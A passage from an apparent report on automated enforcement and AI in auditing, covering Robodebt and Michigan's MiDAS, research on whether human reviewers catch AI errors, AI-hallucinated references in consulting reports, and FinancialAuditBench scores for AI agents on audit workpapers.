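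The government refunded the money, cancelled the unpaid debts and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The inquiry later revealed documents the claimants had never seen, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. Individually assessed payments may continue until July 2028. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

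The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, a plain-language explanation of how they are made, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decision systems. Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, says the government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

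### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to automate findings of unemployment benefit fraud. Its method was much like Robodebt's. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software spread a worker's earnings for a quarter over every week in it, even if the worker had truthfully reported no income in some of those weeks.

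A mismatch triggered a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion. The person had ten days to answer. Certain answers led automatically to a finding of fraud. So did failing to reply, as the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) notes, and many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explains that a person could have carried out any stage except generating the questionnaire. But the agency could let the software handle every stage, from the first flag to collecting the money. The agency took wages and tax refunds, and demanded penalties that Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, puts at 400%.

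People quote several error rates for MiDAS because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed different groups of cases. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports the first review, and the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
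|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer, final review (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the final review (2017) | 62,784 | about 70% |

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS could find a mismatch between two records, but its only evidence of intent was a ticked box or an unanswered questionnaire.

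The agency reversed a smaller share of the cases that reached an investigator, but that share was still 44%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, gives the main reason. In 72% of the reversals up to that point, the original finding relied on averaged wages, the same misleading figure the software had used. The two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped.

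Michigan's state auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of the unemployment fraud findings that people appealed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals were slow, and FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

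In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes the agency's head of policy, who testified that he had recommended against the fraud-detection rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The director turned off automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, a US Department of Labor official told her that a finding of fraud "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that she could find no such limit in the federal rules.

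The agency has since left findings of fraud to trained staff. It set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. The agency counted about 40,000 false accusations caused by the system's errors, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The court gave the $20 million settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic decisions.

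### What carries over to language models

Robodebt and MiDAS both followed fixed rules and did not use language models. The judge in the Michigan case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Their error rates therefore don't show how often a language model would accuse the wrong person. A language model might have read the student's termination letter and noticed that the job ended in December. It might also have treated two students in identical circumstances differently, or given a convincing reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Anyone who read Robodebt's rules could find its central mistake, and government lawyers did. A language model's mistakes may be less regular and harder to prove.

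The way the two authorities used the output is still relevant. They treated a discrepancy as proof, made the accused person disprove it and counted silence against them, all of which would have been unfair even with a better model.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who says the inquiry's basic message was that "there should have been a human in the loop". This is correct but incomplete, because the Australian department also ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise debts when people did not respond. Together with the investigators' cases in Michigan, this suggests that adding a person achieves little if that person can accept the same poor evidence. The official needs a duty to obtain evidence that meets the legal test, and the authority to drop the case without it.

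Appeals are a weak remedy for a fault that affects everyone. Gilman argues that individual hearings are vital but cannot deal with harm on the scale of an automated system, and that any compensation comes years late. The Australian tribunal's record supports her argument, since it repeatedly reached the right answer but only for one person at a time. An authority that automates accusations therefore also needs an official who looks for patterns in the appeals it loses and can stop the whole system. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases raising significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials.

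### How authorities use AI now

Securities and tax authorities mostly describe AI as a tool for selecting cases and handling information. The SEC has used data analysis for several years to find companies that may have manipulated their earnings, and brought its first cases from that programme in 2020. In August 2025 it set up an AI task force, which it said would extend what its staff can do. The agency's commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. In March 2025 they took back the power to approve formal investigations, which they had delegated to the head of enforcement.

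The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in 2023 that AI had helped it choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. The agency then lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. In May of that year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI could help improve tax collection. Replacing investigators with AI is riskier than giving AI to investigators, because fewer people remain to investigate what it flags. Gilman describes the same pattern elsewhere in the federal government in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency alleged widespread fraud in benefit programmes, dismissed staff and turned to AI to detect fraud.

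Public auditors have found gaps in how tax authorities control these tools. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models it uses to select tax returns for research into unpaid tax. Australia's National Audit Office concluded in February 2025 that the Australian Taxation Office, whose income data was used in Robodebt, had only partly effective arrangements for governing AI, and that 74% of its AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. Missing records would make it harder to find out whether the models chose the wrong taxpayers, though neither finding means that they did.

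In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) said in August 2025 that it used AI to monitor social media only in criminal investigations and under legal oversight. The same month, a tribunal ordered it to disclose whether it used AI when checking companies' claims for research tax relief. A tax adviser had asked because he suspected that AI had written some of HMRC's letters, and HMRC had refused to confirm or deny it. A company that receives such a letter needs to know whether an official has considered its claim. Authorities could make their assurances about human decisions more convincing by publishing how often officials reject a model's recommendations.

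### The case for AI in enforcement

Authorities with too few staff also do harm. During the pandemic, criminals stole an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion from American unemployment programmes, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid, according to official figures that Gilman cites. She attributes most of today's benefits fraud to organised groups that use stolen identities, and describes agencies too short of staff to cope with demand. Michigan's agency, which by then left findings of fraud to its staff, may have paid out as much as $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*.

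The same agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state auditor's finding reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims were probably false, but an honest claimant stuck in that queue went without money, just like one whom MiDAS had accused. Software is well suited to part of this work, such as detecting that forty claims in different names use one bank account, which an official who reads one file at a time would miss.

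Human selection can also be biased. Gilman describes how officials in the United States searched benefit recipients' homes and tested them for drugs long before algorithms were used, because they presumed that poor people, especially poor people of colour, were cheating. She also warns that algorithms trained on the resulting records can repeat the bias. But an authority can at least test a model by running it on thousands of cases and comparing whom it picks, which is much harder with the hunches of several hundred officials.

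Tax audits show why the people who set a model's goal matter so much. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not collect data on race. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. The researchers calculated that the gap would narrow if the IRS selected returns for the total amount of tax under-reported instead of for errors in claiming such credits. An official reviewing a single return could not have seen this problem, and reviewing individual cases more carefully would not have fixed it.

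A shortage of staff does not justify automating every possible case. Robodebt's designers identified 866,857 discrepancies in three years of records, and compliance officers working at the old pace would have needed more than 40 years to review them. But the inquiry thought that most of the money was probably in the 20,000 or so files the officers had already reviewed for each year. An authority in that position would probably benefit more from a model that helps its officers choose the right 20,000 files than from one that sends a letter about every discrepancy.

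## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Partners, bank analysts and enforcement officials can protect people from a faulty AI system only if they notice its faults. How many faults survive a review depends on how often the system gets something wrong and what share of those mistakes the reviewer misses:

errors left = error rate × share missed

If 31 of every 100 workpapers from an AI agent contain a fault, a reviewer who catches 80% of the faults leaves about six bad workpapers in the file (0.31 × 0.20 = 0.062), and one who catches half leaves about 15 (0.31 × 0.50 = 0.155). A firm can estimate the error rate by testing the tool, but it has to test its own reviewers to learn what share of the faults they miss.

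Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct work. If the more careful reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the 69 sound workpapers, the number of faulty workpapers rises from about six to nearly ten.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds time to the formula, using a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If a reviewer who looks steadily needs κ minutes on average to find a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

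1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, a reviewer needs about eight minutes per workpaper to catch 80% of the faults and 15 minutes to catch 95%. The best review time depends on how often the reviewer expects a fault and on the consequences of missing one. If a missed fault takes ten hours to fix later and a caught one takes ten minutes, the best policy on Lijo's assumptions is to spend 18 minutes on each workpaper from a tool with a 31% error rate. This leaves faults in 0.85% of workpapers. A reviewer who thinks the tool errs a tenth as often as it does will stop after six and a half minutes and leave faults in 8.5% of workpapers.

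The model also implies that a more accurate tool may not reduce errors in the finished work. Sensible reviewers check less when the tool improves, so the improvement saves time instead, until the tool is good enough to need no checking. Lijo assumes that each piece of work has at most one important fault, and tested the model only on an AI reviewer, so experiments on people are needed to show whether human reviewers behave this way.

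### Trusting the tool too much

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, compared auditors who relied on an automated tool's work with auditors who relied on the same work from a colleague. Those who relied on the tool were less sceptical. Peters found no sign that they were also less vigilant in their next task, so the loss of scepticism seems limited to the tool's output.

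Other professions show the same pattern. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that either a person or an AI had awarded it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, and that they were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand if they thought an AI had awarded it.

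Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy, even when the reviewers are very experienced. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

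Experiments on auditors mostly measure how sceptical they are, not what share of a tool's errors they catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured catch rates on a task close to basic audit work, in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the errors in which a digit was wrong, about 77% of those in which the figure belonged to another year or category, and only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

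At these catch rates, reviewers would miss about six of the 31 faulty workpapers if all of them contained wrong digits, and about 21 if all of them misapplied a rule. Auditors should do better than that, because they know the revenue rules much better than online workers know emissions rules. But a firm that quotes one catch rate for all faults is probably hiding a big difference between copying errors and errors of judgement, and the errors of judgement usually matter more.

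There is also evidence that automation bias is weaker in real work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The radiologists, who were experts doing something very close to their normal work, are an exception.

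### Trusting it too little

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) examines the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from a computer. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 senior staff from the four largest audit firms. They audited a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the sum it sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All participants saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

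When the bank had used a structured method based on detailed market data, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if specialists had contradicted the bank, but only $11.2 million if the AI system had. The bank's method looked rigorous, but management had picked the two most favourable of three property price indices. When the bank had instead relied on its loan officers' judgement, auditors gave the AI system's evidence about as much weight as the specialists'.

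This result is less solid than its frequent citation suggests. The researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered part of the case, and the key effect is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes them (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had ever used AI on an audit, so future auditors may react differently.

Auditors can also fail to act on a tool's warning because they had no part in building the tool. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment with 173 audit practitioners. A data-analysis test showed that a company's sales looked normal apart from one inconsistent section, a possible sign of fraud. Among those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% said the inconsistency needed following up and took it to their boss or to management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited the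 test from somebody else. The researchers attribute the gap to a weaker sense of ownership. The test did not involve AI, but nearly every auditor who uses an AI tool from the firm's central team has inherited it.

Over-reliance and under-reliance on a tool often have the same effect. An auditor who accepts a tool's clean result and an auditor who dismisses its warning both leave management's figure unchallenged. Both also avoid extra work and an argument with the client, which may partly explain their decisions.

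Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that some resistance to AI is self-protection by auditors who fear that their expertise is losing its value. They asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills, and the weakest were often digital. The auditors then read advice from a valuation specialist who thought management's estimate was too aggressive. If the specialist had relied heavily on AI, auditors who had written about their weaknesses gave the advice less weight and thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strengths did not. The researchers accept that auditors also have good reasons for caution, including tools whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

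In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same people also made less effort when the AI was confident. A firm therefore cannot fix its reviews just by telling staff to trust the tool less, because some of them will ignore its correct warnings and still skim the cases where it is confidently wrong.

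### Accountants who use generative AI at work

The best field evidence comes from bookkeeping. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants. They also worked with a company that sells AI accounting software to analyse hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms. The software suggests a category for each transaction and gives a confidence level for the suggestion.

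Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that AI users closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. Part of the difference may be because busier and better-organised accountants adopted AI sooner. None of these figures measures errors, and a more detailed ledger is more useful only if the transactions are in the right categories.

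In a small pilot experiment, Choi and Xie randomly gave some participants AI assistance, and those participants categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others. This is good evidence that a person with AI can do better at a routine task than a person without it, but it does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the participants caught.

*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports field data showing that experienced accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff more often accepted its output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers' view that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. In the survey, 62% of accountants said they worried about errors in AI-generated work, but that worry does not seem to be enough to make people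 look for them.

Confidence scores can help reviewers choose what to check if low-confidence answers contain more mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns against assuming this for language models. A model's internal probability is the chance that a particular word comes next, not the chance that an accounting conclusion is correct. A firm would have to compare the scores with known answers before letting staff skip high-confidence items.

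### What makes a fault easy to miss

Generative AI removes some of the clues that reviewers use to find errors. A trainee who does not understand a contract often writes a vague or muddled note, which prompts the supervisor to ask questions, but a language model can write a clear, well-organised note about a contract it has misread. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes such errors as leaving no obvious trace, so nothing prompts the reader to check. The article argues that experts are partly protected because they can compare the answer with what they already know. An auditor who knows the client's business can spot an implausible sales figure this way, but not an invented shipping date that looks like all the others.

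Reviewers take longer to find faults in long documentation. In Lijo's model, if an agent's workpaper is so long that finding a fault takes ten minutes on average instead of five, a reviewer who still spends eight minutes will catch about 55% of the faults instead of 80%. Out of every 100 workpapers, the number with faults that survive review then rises from about six to about 14. An agent can easily produce twenty pages, so a firm that rewards thorough-looking files may get longer workpapers and worse reviews.

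Time pressure has a similar effect. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide. In their own experiment, workers who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also changed more correct figures. The researchers did not assign people to work quickly or slowly, so careful people may have taken longer. Time is a practical problem in audits because many companies end their financial year in December and need their audits finished in the same few months.

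Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business says that if nothing is ever wrong, "your brain will tune out." Suppose a firm improves its agent so that the share of workpapers containing a fault falls from 31% to 5%, but its reviewers' catch rate drops from 80% to 50% because they have stopped expecting faults. The share of workpapers with an uncaught fault would fall from about 6% to 2.5%, but it would have fallen to 1% if the reviewers had stayed alert.

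Beck and colleagues found that making the first three figures all correct or all wrong did not change how well people checked the next seven. But ten figures take only a few minutes to check. An auditor may become complacent only after months of correct output, and experiments rarely last that long.

### Juniors who never learned the task

Firms may run short of competent reviewers if AI agents take over the routine tests from which juniors now learn. In Accounting Today, a writer who builds AI for auditors makes a version of this argument, asking who will develop the judgement to "catch what the machine missed". Fieldguide, an audit software company, reports that a PCAOB paper on conversations with audit committee chairs raised the same worry about new auditors, as well as a concern about complacency.

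In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters suggest that using AI may also reduce auditors' motivation. People tend to work with more interest when they have some control, feel competent and have contact with colleagues. An auditor who prompts a model and reviews its answer may have less of all three, and may then think less carefully about later tasks that do not involve AI. The researchers planned to have auditors either work through a loan-loss task themselves or prompt a model to do it, then measure their motivation and the quality of their judgement on another task. The paper is a proposal and has no results. Peters's earlier finding that automation did not reduce vigilance in the next task is some evidence against the prediction, although it concerned a different kind of automation.

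There is little direct evidence that auditors are losing skill. Juniors accepted uncertain output more readily in Choi and Xie's data, and inexperienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often. But these findings show that beginners know less than experts, which was true before AI. To show that AI causes a loss of skill, researchers would need to follow two groups of trainees for several years, one with AI agents and one without.

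AI can also help beginners. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best. But identifying risks with AI's help is a different skill from noticing what the AI missed, and a junior auditor who can do only the first is a poor reviewer.

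### Changes that improve the review

One well-supported change is to have people reach their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which this reduced over-reliance. The method also fits the FRC's advice that a reviewer may need an independent view. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cautions that the benefit may not carry over unchanged to professional accounting, where compulsory checks can become a formality and people can grow attached to a mistaken first answer. The method also takes time, so it suits important judgements best.

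Peters tried a method that requires less effort from the reviewer. He put auditors into a frame of mind for arguing against a position, which reduced the loss of scepticism that came with automated work. In practice, a reviewer might have to write down the best reason to think the agent's conclusion is wrong before approving it. It is unclear whether the effect would last after a reviewer had written many such notes.

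Showing people the AI's reasoning helps less than one might expect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in right and wrong answers alike, while clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong ones. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify. Links cannot reveal omissions, but for the £40,000 sale, a link to the line in the shipping record is more useful than a paragraph on why the dates agree, because the reviewer can follow the link in seconds, while the paragraph may only repeat the AI's mistake.

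Background on how a test works can make auditors take its warnings more seriously. In the experiment with inherited tests, a memo describing how the test had been developed raised the share of auditors who followed up the warning from 26% to 34%. This is a useful gain for a short document, but about two thirds still did not follow it up. Research by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, reported by Gies College of Business (2025), indicates that how a firm describes an algorithm's ability to adapt affects how much people rely on it. For auditors who undervalue AI-supported advice, Peecher and colleagues recommend a brief exercise, in addition to technical training, in which they reflect on their professional strengths.

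Firms should also look at how much extra work reviewers create for themselves when they find a fault. Half the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and let more errors through, but they also made fewer unnecessary changes, so their overall accuracy was about the same. The extra work was typing one number, whereas an audit reviewer who rejects a workpaper may have to write a note, wait for a new version and explain the delay to a manager.

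Paying people to be accurate has not worked well. Beck and colleagues offered a 75 pence bonus to the best 10% of workers, and it made no meaningful difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a similar result for people rating the accuracy of statements, with or without AI assistance. Auditors have much more at stake than a small bonus, since they can lose their licences. Still, both results suggest that many reviewers miss errors because they cannot see them, rather than from lack of effort.

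It may sometimes be better to assign a case to a person or an AI than to both. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist. An audit firm cannot hand whole audits to an AI, since the partner has to review the evidence. But it could let an agent match routine invoices, with people checking a sample, and have people test the difficult December sales from scratch.

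A firm can test which of these changes works for its own staff by planting known faults in a few workpapers and counting how many its reviewers catch. The firm has to remove the faults before anyone relies on the file. The count would supply the missing number in the formula at the start of this section, and knowing that a fault might be planted could also keep reviewers attentive.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

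In 2025, Deloitte had to correct a report it had written for the Australian government. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, an expert in welfare law found that the report cited studies and publications that did not exist, misquoted a judge and contained a false reference to a court decision. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model for at least part of the work. The government said the substance of the report had not changed.

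The case shows that a large firm with plenty of qualified staff can release work with faults that anyone could have found by looking up the references. Either nobody looked, or somebody did and the corrections never reached the final version. The case cannot show how often audit reviewers miss faults, because this was consulting work. The audit standards on evidence, review and documentation did not apply, and audit inspectors would not have examined the file.

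In another such case, reported by AB magazine, a publication for accountants, EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026 after an investigation suggested that up to 60% of its references were hallucinations. The report's summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion. A reader could have caught this contradiction without checking any sources. In June 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero identified inaccurate case studies in a KPMG International report about agentic AI.

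Outsiders discovered these mistakes because the reports were public. Audit workpapers are confidential, and hardly anyone outside the firm sees them except inspectors. If an AI agent invents a shipping date in a workpaper and the reviewer misses it, no outside expert is likely to see the workpaper and notice the error.

### Whether a reviewer can make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, compared 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. He argued that such policies can do harm by giving false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid the question of whether it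 should use the system at all.

Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the proposal. Michigan's experience partly supports him, since the agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that had gone through an investigator.

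An obvious reply is that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. A reviewer who catches half the faults in 31 bad workpapers prevents about 15 of them from doing damage. This is correct if the organisation would have used the system anyway. But if it adopts the system only because it has a reviewer, the fair comparison is with the old way of working. Suppose staff without AI left faults in 10% of workpapers. The agent and a reviewer who catches 80% of its faults leave about 6%, which is better. With a reviewer who catches half, they leave about 15%, and the firm has made its audits worse while pointing to a human safeguard. The reviewer has to catch at least 68% of the faults for the firm to break even:

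1 − 0.10/0.31 ≈ 0.68

Another reply is that Green wrote about government, and much of the research he used concerned judges, police and officials. Auditors have professional training, a duty to be sceptical and a licence they can lose. Experts doing familiar work also show weaker automation bias, which gives this reply some force, but the experiments on auditors are not reassuring enough to settle the matter. In enforcement, an accused person's right to be heard is a further reason to involve humans, whatever share of errors they catch. Green's proposal is compatible with that right. He objects to treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe, and a firm can answer him by measuring what its reviewers catch.

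The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person absorbs the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

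The comparison fits a junior auditor with 300 workpapers to approve by Friday, but it fits an engagement partner less well. The partner chooses to take responsibility, is well paid for it, and can demand more time or refuse to sign. Liability also gives the partner a reason to check, and a regulator can look beyond whoever approved the workpaper and hold the firm's leaders responsible.

These replies depend on what regulators and firms do after a failure. It is easier to discipline the person who initialed the workpaper than to show that the firm gave everyone too little time. To tell whether the reviewer was careless or the job was impossible, an investigator needs to know how many workpapers the reviewer had that week, how long each one was, and whether colleagues missed the same fault. Firms' software could already record most of this, and those records would protect a conscientious junior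 much better than a policy of having a human in the loop.

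## How AI agents score on audit and bookkeeping work

Researchers first tested language models in accounting on the profession's qualifying exams. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four exams for public accountants, management accountants, internal auditors and tax advisers. Each prompt included ten worked examples (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, *APEX-Accounting*, 2026).

Exam questions usually include the facts a candidate needs, but an auditor testing the £40,000 sale has to find the shipping record among hundreds of files, notice that it contradicts the invoice, and write a conclusion that a colleague can check. Two tests from 2026, one for audits and one for bookkeeping, come much closer to this kind of work.

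### Partial credit, strict passes and repeated attempts

In both tests, graders compare the agent's work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. Partial credit is the share of criteria met. The strict pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every criterion. For example, an agent preparing a workpaper on December sales might meet nine of ten criteria but put a January delivery in the wrong year. It would get 90% partial credit and fail the strict standard.

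Small error rates add up quickly under strict grading. If an agent has a 95.84% chance of meeting each of ten independent checks, it will meet all ten only about 65% of the time:

0.9584¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Researchers also have agents repeat each task, because the same model can give a different answer each time. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent passes a workpaper task in six of eight attempts. If you pick two of the eight at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one passed (pass@2) and a 54% chance that both did (pass^2). As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

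A high pass@k helps a firm only if someone can tell which attempt was right, which for a workpaper means reviewing several versions. Pass^k is more useful to an engagement partner, who needs to know whether the agent can do the same job correctly every time.

### Junior audit work at six invented companies

FinancialAuditBench, released in September 2026, has 45 tasks in which an agent completes a workpaper and 45 in which it reviews a completed one. The tasks involve six fictional companies, all manufacturers or staffing businesses. Because real audit files are confidential, Huang and colleagues took statistics from past audits and added random noise, so that including or leaving out any one audit would barely change the statistics. A program then used them to generate companies whose invoices, ledgers and bank records fit together. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours building and checking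 the material.

The agent does the work of a junior auditor. It receives the audit plan, the assessed risks and a template listing the procedures, but it cannot ask the client for anything. The rubrics average ten checks per workpaper, based on answers that licensed accountants prepared or reviewed. The checks cover only selected points, so a workpaper that passes may still contain errors elsewhere. Huang and colleagues left out parts of workpapers affected by faults in the invented files. This makes the grading fairer, but it also makes the task less messy than a real audit.

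Eleven models attempted each completion task eight times:

| Model | Partial credit | Strict pass rate | Passed all eight attempts | Passed at least one of eight | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.84% | 69.17% | 44% | 87% | $3.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.81% | 65.83% | 31% | 82% | $6.49 |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.12% | 47.22% | 18% | 64% | $1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.41% | 44.17% | 18% | 64% | $0.91 |
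| GPT-6 Astra | 90.95% | 43.61% | 13% | 76% | $2.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.66% | 40.28% | 7% | 64% | $0.40 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 89.62% | 39.44% | 13% | 67% | $1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.31% | 33.06% | 2% | 60% | $0.14 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.56% | 29.44% | 16% | 58% | $0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.01% | 28.89% | 0% | 58% | $0.63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.88% | 27.50% | 18% | 44% | $1.80 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a strict pass rate of 69.17%, slightly above the 65% that ten independent checks would give. The other 31% of its workpapers failed at least one check, and the earlier calculations about human reviewers use this error rate. The score does not distinguish serious misjudgements from small slips.

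The ranking also depends on how much computing each model could use. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works on a problem before answering, and almost all the models ran at medium. When Huang and colleagues varied this setting for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, its strict pass rate rose from 23.61% at the lowest effort to 71.11% at the highest, above Claude Opus 5.5's score at medium effort. An attempt at the highest effort took 25 minutes and cost $8.27, much less than several hours of an auditor's time, so the table probably understates what a firm could get from these models by paying for more computing.

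The researchers did not report a human score for comparison because too few auditors completed the workpapers and their experience varied too much. It is therefore unclear whether a first-year trainee would pass more or fewer than 69% of the workpapers. Most of the researchers worked at Modus Audit, a company that supported the project, but they have released the tasks and grading code so that others can check the results.

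### What the agents got wrong

Auditors compared some of the agents' workpapers with the reference versions and found four recurring errors:

- Agents added information without considering its effect on the rest of the workpaper. For example, they entered figures in a table that did not belong in the column's total.
- They gave up searching too early. In one case, an agent looked at a schedule of shipments around the year end, found too little detail and concluded that the detail was unavailable, although the full shipping log contained it.
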